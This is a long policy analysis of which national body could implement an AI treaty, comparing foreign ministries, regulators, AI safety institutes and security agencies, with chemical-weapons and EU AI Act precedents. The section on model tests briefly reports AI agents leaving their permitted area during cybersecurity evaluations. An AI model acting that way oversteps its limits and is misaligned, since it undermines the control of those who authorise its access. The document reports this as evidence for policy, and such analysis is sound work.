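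By 2026, the economic ministries had taken over the US-China talks on AI. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly about a plan for new talks, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the plan some days later, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, set up an AI dialogue within those negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* attributes this account to China's commerce ministry. The American side at the New York talks on 20 September included Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

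Who leads AI talks for the United States seems to depend more on the forum and the other country than on the subject. Shortly before the meeting, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks. A senior American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer were mainly responsible for dealings with China, according to a report on the Axios story by the Chinese news site Guancha. Earlier that month, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, led the AI discussions among G20 ministers.

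China's foreign ministry still has a public role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the AI dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI. A vice premier leads the talks, the commerce ministry announces their results and the foreign ministry explains what they mean, which resembles the division of labour in China's chemical authority.

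China and the United States describe their AI dialogue differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session took place during the September trade talks, while Yeni Şafak reported that the US administration expected the first talks in November. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House refers to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. These differences do little harm in an informal dialogue, but in a treaty they could determine which systems inspectors may examine. Foreign ministry lawyers routinely negotiate such terms.

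The same weakness showed in November. Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any decision to start a major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that none of the written statements released after the talks contained the agreement. A government that wanted to hold either side to it would have little evidence beyond a finance minister's summary on television. Ihlen's reply in 1919 was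 also oral, but he gave it to a diplomat of the state concerned, on a matter within his own responsibilities.

Hosting the dialogue within trade talks also weakens one of the objections to foreign ministries, because a finance minister who discusses tariffs, rare earths and AI in the same few hours has at least as many opportunities as a foreign minister to exchange a concession on one for a concession on another. Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, which suggests that they tried to keep some subjects apart. Bessent led the dialogue, but the US Department of Commerce ran one of the policies that China cared about most, and it tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began.

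Foreign ministries have not necessarily lost AI diplomacy for good. The US–China dialogue is an exchange of views between two governments, but a treaty open to all countries would need a long legal text and probably a conference of its members, tasks that governments usually give to diplomats. Such forums already exist. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes how the United Nations brought all 193 of its member states together in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Responsibility for leading the American side has also moved from the State Department and the National Security Council to the Treasury in little more than two years. A national authority that followed the lead negotiator would have moved too, and its staff would have had to adjust to new superiors, and perhaps new computer systems, while declarations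 kept arriving. A permanent office in the foreign ministry would at least have avoided that disruption.

The dialogue's most practical result so far is a plan for a direct channel through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents, which is close to what a focal point does. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the next round would be on 27 November, but no account of it appears to have been published. Until the governments settle the staffing, an official in Beijing with an urgent warning about a Chinese model may not know whether to call the Treasury, the State Department or the White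 House.

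## The case for a regulator or the ministry responsible for the industry

Most of a national authority's daily work is with domestic companies. The UK's chemical weapons authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year but received only five OPCW inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). An AI treaty would probably produce a similar imbalance. If a country had 50 companies above the chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, its national authority would need about 200 company returns a year to compile four registers for the technical body. The case for a regulator or an industry ministry is that it already knows these companies, collects data from them and can penalise them.

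Data that an office collects for another purpose can expose a false declaration. Ireland's chemical weapons authority is its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA). The HSA also leads on REACH, the EU's system for registering chemicals, and on the EU's rules against major chemical accidents, according to *Health and Safety Authority*, its entry in the Irish government's data catalogue. If a plant leaves a chemical out of its weapons declaration, the HSA may already have a record of it. An AI authority inside an energy ministry could similarly check declarations against grid connection records, because a large data centre needs a grid connection. This check would miss the smallest declarable clusters, since 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts at their rated power.

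Regulators also have experience with reluctant companies. They send reminders, give companies time to correct their figures, and fine those that don't. A diplomat has fewer options when a company is three weeks late with its chip data, and may not have a contact there.

An industry ministry helps companies invest, hire and export, so it has a conflict of interest if it also polices them. Its minister is a politician who can usually overrule officials on a particular case. An independent regulator has its own statute and head, and the minister normally sets its budget and general policy but can't tell it which company to fine. This protects the regulator when enforcement would hurt a firm the government wants to please. The ministry has an advantage in dealing with other countries, because its minister sits in the cabinet and can more easily get permission to speak for the state.

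The UK uses both models for two rather similar inspectorates. Its chemical weapons authority is part of a ministry, but a regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is responsible for nuclear safeguards. The ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes two duties similar to those of a national authority: regulating the companies that hold nuclear material, and making sure that the UK meets its international obligations. The ONR also helps IAEA inspectors do their work. It took over the domestic safeguards system at the end of 2020, when the UK left the arrangements of Euratom, the European nuclear community.

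### The UK authority and its changes of department

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals to give the Secretary of State any information requested and to admit OPCW inspectors. Producing, possessing or using a Schedule 1 chemical requires a licence. In 2025, the authority issued these licences to 11 organisations for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, two of which were allowed to produce the chemicals. Even this authority depends on another ministry for part of its work, because a unit in the Department for Business and Trade issues export licences.

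*Chemical Weapons Convention*, the CWC UK National Authority's guide to the declaration form, explains that companies file their declarations through the UK Energy Portal, which fills in parts of the form and shows what they declared before. The authority then sends the national declaration to The Hague. In 2025, it submitted the figures on past activities 13 days before the deadline and both sets of figures on planned activities about six weeks early.

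The UK authority also collects more information about each company than the OPCW needs. The UK sets no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so firms below the international thresholds still report to the authority, which adds their figures to the national totals. In 2025, 253 organisations reported in this way, compared with 66 that declared the production of unlisted organic chemicals and nine that declared Schedule 2 activities. An AI authority could do the same with chips. With a lower national threshold, it would at least learn about laboratories just small enough to stay off the draft treaty's register.

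The authority has changed departments several times. It began in the Department of Trade and Industry and later moved to the Department of Energy and Climate Change. In 2016, it moved to a new department that combined business and energy, and when the government split that department in February 2023, it went to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. These moves followed wider reorganisations of business and energy policy, and chemical weapons do not seem to have been a consideration.

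The legal powers survived each move. The 1996 act gives them to "the Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any secretary of state, so Parliament didn't have to amend the act whenever a prime minister reorganised the departments. Australia achieved a similar result by giving powers to a named office. The British method is simpler, but it leaves the powers with a politician.

The records survived too, and the annual report for 2025 has an unbroken series of declarations and inspections going back to 1997. The number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals rose from 132 in 1997 to 153 a year later but had fallen to 66 by 2025, while the number declaring Schedule 3 chemicals fell from 11 to none. An AI authority's workload would more likely grow.

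The last reorganisation did not stop reporting to Parliament but may have delayed it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2022 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2023) went to the printers on 28 November 2023, nine months after the reorganisation, while the report for 2025 was ready by 2 July 2026. Companies have also had to learn new addresses, and the contacts page of the 2025 report misspells the current email address.

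The Department of Trade and Industry dealt with chemical manufacturers on many subjects, but the ministry that now hosts the authority is mainly concerned with electricity, gas, nuclear power and the climate. The authority still seems to know the companies, because it has its own database and writes to them every year. This weakens part of the case for an industry ministry. After nearly thirty years, the authority's staff and files probably matter more than the rest of the ministry's work. A new authority, however, would have no files and would need the ministry's contacts.

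### Ireland and Spain

Ireland made its workplace safety regulator the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention and used as many of the regulator's existing administrative arrangements as possible. The Irish Statute Book's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (1997) dates from 19 May 1997, three weeks after the convention took effect. It allows the government to substitute another body by regulation, so moving the authority wouldn't require a new act.

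The act lets the regulator appoint its own officers to enforce the convention. If an officer is already certified as a workplace inspector, that certificate also counts as a warrant under the Chemical Weapons Act. The officer may enter the site at any reasonable time, demand information, copy records, take samples, and install monitoring instruments and seals. Forced entry requires a warrant from a judge, which is valid for one month.

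An OPCW inspector has no power of his own over an Irish company, so the act also allows the regulator to issue him a certificate that gives him the powers of an Irish officer, subject to any conditions written on it. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same problem, and a government could issue them similar certificates for data centres. A certificate might allow them to read training logs, for example, but prohibit them from copying a model's weights.

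The regulator helps companies as well as policing them. In its guide *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Health and Safety Authority says that firms will get one to five days' notice of an inspection, or perhaps more. It can send a representative beforehand to explain the process to managers, and during the inspection it asks the OPCW team for clarification on the company's behalf. It also helps the company protect commercial secrets, and unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the act is a crime. This help gives companies some reason to cooperate before anyone threatens them with a fine.

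Spain is closer to the industry ministry model. The OPCW recorded in 2008 that the Spanish authority's secretariat was in the "Secretariat of Industry and Energy", with support from other parts of the government. Spain has reorganised its ministries several times since, so the name may be out of date. The arrangement puts the staff who prepare declarations alongside the officials who deal with industry on other matters.

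### What EU governments chose for AI

The closest comparison in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, each member state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that test certain AI systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can penalise companies that break the rules. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one must be its single point of contact.

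The single point of contact does a similar job to a focal point. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it in *Single Point of Contact* as the central contact for the European Commission and for authorities in other member states. Article 70 goes further than the CWC by requiring the authorities to act independently and to have enough staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI, data, cybersecurity and several other subjects. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and staff.

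EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 single points of contact, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

The Greek news site ot.gr reported that 16 countries were still late on 9 November 2026, more than 15 months after the deadline. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not named an authority, and the other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. That leaves 11 countries that had finished.

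The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, gives more detail about the bodies in its country-by-country overview of June 2026. It counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority. Their single points of contact were:

| Kind of body | Countries |
|---|---|
| Communications regulator, in Finland's case also responsible for transport | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia |
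| Agency for digital government or digital innovation | Denmark, Malta |
| Minister responsible for enterprise | Hungary, Ireland |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy |

Hungary is on this list, although the November count records it as having no authority. The institute cites a 2025 government decree. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

Most governments whose choice was still provisional also preferred existing bodies. Latvia chose its consumer protection centre and Luxembourg its data protection commission. Spain instead set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023, although it had used its industry administration for the chemical weapons treaty. Poland also planned a new commission.

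No country in the overview put its foreign ministry in charge. That is some evidence that governments think of AI supervision as work with companies, but these countries were implementing an EU law about products. They might choose differently for a treaty that involves foreign inspectors.

Ireland's choice shows that the role of regulator can be split among several offices. The government named 15 existing authorities and announced that it was among the few member states ready to enforce the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The minister for enterprise became the single point of contact until a national AI office is created. An Irish company with a question about chemicals has one regulator to ask, but under the AI Act it may first have to find out which of the 15 authorities is responsible for its product.

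The delays suggest that the first register under an AI treaty may take longer than a few months, but they are weak evidence about whether regulators make good hosts. A government that needs a law to give a telecommunications regulator powers over AI companies would probably also need one to give those powers to a foreign ministry.

### The Commission's powers over the largest models

EU states have a further difficulty because an AI treaty would mainly concern general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies use to build products. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises these models. National authorities mostly supervise the AI systems built with them.

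The division also affects some finished products. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model therefore falls under the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that another firm builds on the same model usually falls under a national authority.

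The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

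A national authority would want these powers, but a national regulator in the EU doesn't have them. If the technical body of an AI treaty asked Finland about a training run by a company in Helsinki, Finland's communications regulator couldn't use the AI Act to demand the documentation of a general-purpose model. It would have to ask the AI Office, which could demand the documentation to enforce EU law but might not be free to give it to foreign inspectors.

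Chips present less of a problem, because the AI Act regulates models and systems and contains no register of computing clusters. A national law could therefore give a regulator the power to compile one. Reports on training runs would be harder to arrange. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risks, and its developer has extra duties. The draft treaty's upper limit is a tenth of that, so many of the runs that inspectors would need to approve are too small for the Commission's strictest rules, and some might produce specialised models that the Commission doesn't supervise at all. A member state would have to pass new legislation for these runs without conflicting with the AI Act.

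The Commission could also take on part of the work itself, as it does in nuclear safeguards, where its Euratom inspectors check civil nuclear material across the EU and work alongside the IAEA. It is interested in an agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking one on AI security, and that the EU has backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

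Staffing may be the more immediate obstacle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. A unit that size could not carry out continuous verification across 27 countries while also enforcing the AI Act. Member states would still need officials who could reach a data centre quickly and receive the inspectors.

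### Standing abroad, consumer products and secret sites

The most obvious weakness of a regulator is its standing with other governments. The HSA is Ireland's point of contact for the OPCW's staff, but diplomats speak for the country when the member states meet. The chargé d'affaires delivered Ireland's national statement at the 2016 conference, according to *Ireland at the 21st Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Embassy of Ireland in the Netherlands. A safety regulator can tell the OPCW that a figure in a declaration was wrong. If another government accused Ireland of hiding a chemical plant, the HSA could supply the evidence, but it would be strange for its chief executive to sign Ireland's reply.

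The UK authority has a larger international role. *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, lists helping other member states among the authority's tasks, and the United Kingdom told the OPCW's conference in November 2025 that its authority was working closely with Ghana's. So specialists can have good relations with their counterparts abroad without belonging to a foreign ministry. Those relations may make routine questions easier to settle, but they are less useful when a country is accused of cheating, because the other side then wants a commitment from the government.

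Another objection is that many of the regulators named under the AI Act normally deal with consumer products or services. EU market surveillance is meant to keep unsafe or unlawful products off the market. The AI Act lets the authorities obtain data sets and source code, which is a good start for a treaty. But it largely exempts research and development before a product goes on sale, and a treaty that controls training has to apply to companies before training begins.

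The objection applies more to some regulators than to others. Latvia's consumer centre would have to learn nearly everything about computing clusters, while a communications regulator at least has experience with technical networks and with companies that keep their details secret. Ireland's HSA had to learn about chemical weapons too, but it already inspected chemical plants. For large data centres, the nearest equivalent might be an energy or telecommunications regulator, though it might not have anyone who could check a declared training total.

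Regulators may also have little experience of secret facilities. The UK authority is a partial exception, and its record suggests that a civilian ministry can learn to receive foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Two of the UK's five OPCW inspections in 2025 were at Porton Down, the defence laboratory which houses the country's declared Schedule 1 facility and destroys old chemical weapons. Of the 227 OPCW inspections in the UK between 1997 and 2025, 78 were at Schedule 1 facilities, at sites with old chemical weapons or at former weapons factories.

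The regulators named under the AI Act haven't had this practice, because the act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. France avoids the problem for chemicals by leaving military sites to its defence minister, and an AI authority could leave military data centres to the defence ministry in the same way. It would still have to protect commercial secrets that foreign intelligence services might want, above all model weights. A regulator would probably need security-cleared staff and secure rooms for its files before it could receive its first declaration.

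## The case for a technical AI safety institute

Some of the regulators that EU governments chose for the AI Act would have trouble judging whether a declaration is accurate. Suppose a company declares that it used 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days and that the training run came to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the speed assumed in that draft, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much. The declaration may still be accurate. If the company used a more precise number format, the chips would have run at roughly half that speed, but they could still have done 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so they must also have been idle for more than a third of the month.

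An official who understands the technology will ask for the logs that show when the chips were idle. An authority without such officials can only forward what companies tell it. If the companies make mistakes, the state will submit a false declaration, and the inspectorate will find the errors before the authority does.

AI safety institutes employ the government staff who test frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, argued that only governments can test for risks to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The government also expected the institute's work to lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

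The case for an institute is that it already has the specialists. One good engineer could do the arithmetic above in any ministry, but a consumer regulator or a foreign ministry would have to compete with AI companies to hire specialists, perhaps within the 120 days that the draft allows for the first chip register.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that AI safety institutes would largely carry out. A company could train very large models as long as the institutes found the risk acceptable. Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

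The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which the proposal does not specify. The institutes would set this threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as training methods improve. This would give them considerable power, because the thresholds in the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the later work that improves a model. The institutes' technical staff would therefore decide which companies they oversee, whereas under the CWC the member states decide together which chemicals to list.

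Developers above the threshold would face three audits:

| Audit | What the auditors examine | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether testers can make the model misbehave | AI safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Security | Whether outsiders could steal the weights, code or training data | Could be accredited private firms |
| Governance | Procedures for managing risk, and whether the company takes safety seriously | Could be accredited private firms |

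The model audits would take place during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Auditors would have more access to the model than an ordinary user does. At the highest level, they can read its weights, observe its internal calculations and train it further. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and presents evidence that the risks stay below a set level.

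The abstract of the proposal gives the institutes the authority to pause development, but under the detailed provisions the institutes would decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the member states would have to make sure that the company stops. An institute could therefore do its part without the power to fine a company or enter its premises, but another office would need that power and a duty to act on the institute's finding.

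The developer would have to prove that the risk is acceptable, because the institutes "should be convinced" that it is. This is a demanding standard for a young science. The UK institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. An institute that took the standard literally might never approve anything, while one that relaxed it would be making a political judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Both the minister and the engineers might prefer that engineers not make that judgment.

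The proposal also leaves much of a national authority's work unassigned. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would report their customers' use to "a designated authority" that the proposal doesn't name. An international institution might carry out the on-site inspections, but the proposal doesn't specify who would receive its inspectors. It is thus a better argument for having an institute judge which models are dangerous than for having it host the national authority.

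### The UK and US institutes in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. When a member of Parliament asked about the risks of frontier AI in February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in that department, answered by describing the institute's work (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release.

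Companies give it this access voluntarily. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, praised its technical ability but criticised it for depending on companies' cooperation and not being connected to any regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The following month, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

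The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main task has changed less. On its CAISSI page, NIST still describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

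The U.S. Department of Commerce instructed the centre to make "voluntary agreements" with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities.

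President Trump's executive order of 2 June kept the system voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and that it explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a foreign government would have had to ask what an American test covers.

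Congress funds the American centre, but no statute establishes it. On 25 June, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would do so and provide $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. In mid-November, compulsory rules for frontier developers existed only in bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

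The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, though NIST lists new guidance from it on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing.

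Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre more influence and money.

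The American AI centre has had no statute to protect it, unlike the UK's chemical weapons authority, which had one when it changed departments. The centre's name, leadership and publishing policy have all changed within months. An inspectorate could hardly rely on it to submit a chip register every 90 days until Congress established it in law.

### What a model test can verify

The British institute's recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one, show both the value and the limits of its expertise. According to eWeek, its findings made the question of compulsory testing more urgent, at a time when agents were crossing boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, examiners give an agent a task, specify which systems it may access and record what it does.

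With a complete record, examiners can establish that a particular version of a model left the permitted area under particular conditions. The steps matter as much as the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and examiners who check only the booking will miss the mistake. A government could use a full record to contradict a company's claim that its model is harmless, or to explain to the treaty's technical body why a training run should or should not continue.

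The same test does little to verify the declaration. It can't show how many FLOP went into the model, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. It can't rule out that the company has kept a stronger model to itself. Above all, testing every model a company hands over won't reveal a warehouse of undeclared chips in another town. Scholefield and colleagues would look for such sites using customs and financial data, satellite images, power consumption records and inspections, none of which a team of model testers normally has.

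Test results need careful interpretation, even as evidence of danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. A failed test is evidence of safety only if the testers know how to draw out the model's full ability, since small changes in a question's wording can change the score considerably.

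Institutes would also have to rely on each other's results, because each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Those tests require security clearance and close access to the model. The UK and US institutes showed that cooperation is possible when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the two countries are close allies and the companies were willing. The United States and China would find it much harder to accept each other's results.

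### How an institute could lose its access

A company has good reasons to lend a model without safeguards to an institute that only gives advice. The company gets expert testing and can fix faults before customers or criminals find them. If the institute became the national authority, the same findings might go to an international inspectorate, and from there to governments that support the company's competitors.

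The company could protect itself without breaking its agreement. It could deliver the model two days before release instead of four weeks, answer questions only in writing and have a lawyer attend every call. The institute would still formally have access, but engineers would no longer tell its testers that the model had done something odd the previous night. The government could then know less about its own companies than it did before the treaty.

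No AI safety institute has yet had to report violations to an international body, so there is no direct evidence that this would happen. But the terms of access do change when an institute's instructions change. The American agreements of May 2026 built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Independent testing firms also have no legal powers, and the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

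Aviation is a closer comparison. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American pilots, set up a scheme for them to report hazards and their own mistakes. A year later, the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, because pilots could be more open with an agency that had no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the information. This suggests that even a regulator with ample legal powers may want another body to receive reports from the people it regulates.

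A law could instead compel companies to give access, so the institute would no longer need their goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a British regulator that can demand models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to submit certain models for review before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would guarantee access for qualified testers and auditors and let NIST write the standards.

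Neither the Ada Lovelace Institute nor the two representatives would give the compulsory power to the existing institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator, and the representatives' bill would send the models to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. Either choice would allow the existing institute to remain an adviser, though there may be other reasons for them.

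Compulsory access would probably solve the problem of companies that refuse to hand over a model, but it would do less to make them share what they know about using it. Some developers claim that they can get better performance out of their models than outsiders can, because they know how to phrase the instructions. A company could deliver the right model on time and not mention the technique that doubles the model's score on a hacking test. The law can require the company to submit its own test results and punish it for false ones, but it can hardly punish an engineer for failing to share a hunch about how to get a higher score.

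How much this matters depends on the treaty. Chips, running times and power consumption leave records that a government can demand and check, so an authority under the draft by Scher and colleagues could do most of its counting without relying on voluntary cooperation. The conditional treaty requires somebody to judge how dangerous a model is, and knowledge that isn't written down helps most with that judgment. The institute's expertise would therefore be most useful under the conditional treaty, but the institute would also have the most to lose by becoming an enforcer under that treaty.

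The burden of proof in the conditional treaty would reduce the problem somewhat, because a company that must convince the institute has a reason to explain its model thoroughly. But the company would mainly volunteer evidence in its own favour, as any licence applicant does.

### The institute as a technical arm

A government could instead use the institute's experts without making the institute the national authority. In 2008, the OPCW recorded that Portugal's national authority for chemical weapons was the foreign ministry, and that the research institute housing the authority's secretariat also gave the ministry technical and scientific support. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the institute's staff would check training totals, explain the inspectors' measurements and draft replies to technical questions, while the foreign minister would sign the replies and be responsible for them.

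This arrangement would supply the expertise that foreign ministries lack, but whether it would preserve the companies' trust depends on what the secretariat does. Companies would see its staff as enforcers if those staff had the powers that the OPCW's model decree gives a secretariat, whatever their office was called. Belarus had a looser arrangement in 2008, with no secretariat but a commission of experts from the agencies concerned attached to its authority.

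To remain an adviser, an AI safety institute would have to analyse only information that other offices had collected, and keep the results of its voluntary tests out of the treaty's files. An institute with more than 100 technical staff could perhaps assign separate teams to voluntary testing and treaty analysis, but one with a budget of $10 million a year would probably need the same few people for both.

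Even separate teams could not keep the two jobs fully apart. If a tester finds an unreported training run during a voluntary evaluation, the state has arguably discovered it and, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, must report and stop it. Staying silent would put the country in breach, while reporting the run would show every company that granting voluntary access could lead to enforcement. The treaty could exempt information obtained in this way, but other governments might see the exemption as a way to hide violations the institute has found. Keeping the institute outside the national authority therefore reduces the risk to voluntary access but does not remove it.

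Finland's chemical weapons laboratory, VERIFIN, is only partly comparable to the Portuguese institute, because it serves the OPCW's inspectorate as well as its own government. It belongs to the University of Helsinki and is one of the laboratories the OPCW has approved to analyse samples from inspections. It also seems to do some of the work of Finland's national authority, though the exact division of duties would need checking in Finnish law.

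Approved laboratories must keep passing tests in which they identify unknown chemicals, and the OPCW sends each inspection sample to at least two of them. An AI inspectorate could test institutes in the same way, using models whose hidden abilities it already knew, and have two countries' institutes examine any disputed model. This would make it harder for one government to influence the result. Models are harder to share than chemical samples, which are small and can be used up without harming the owner. A model's weights are very valuable and easy to copy, so the second country's testers would probably have to travel to the model and take away only their conclusions.

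## The case for a security agency

Inspectors under an AI treaty would work close to secrets that are easy to steal. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. The chip register is also sensitive, because a list of every large computing cluster in a country, with locations and connections, would help somebody plan sabotage. A security agency handles secrets like these every day. Its staff have already passed background checks and its computers are cut off from the internet. A regulator could acquire vetted staff and isolated computers, but vetting new staff can take months, perhaps longer than the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for the first register.

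Military computing is even harder for a civilian host to handle. Suppose a resident inspector asks for the electricity records of a hall that the air force rents in a commercial data centre. An official from a communications regulator may not be allowed to know who the tenant is, let alone decide what the inspector may see. A defence official can call the air force and agree on what to show and what to conceal.

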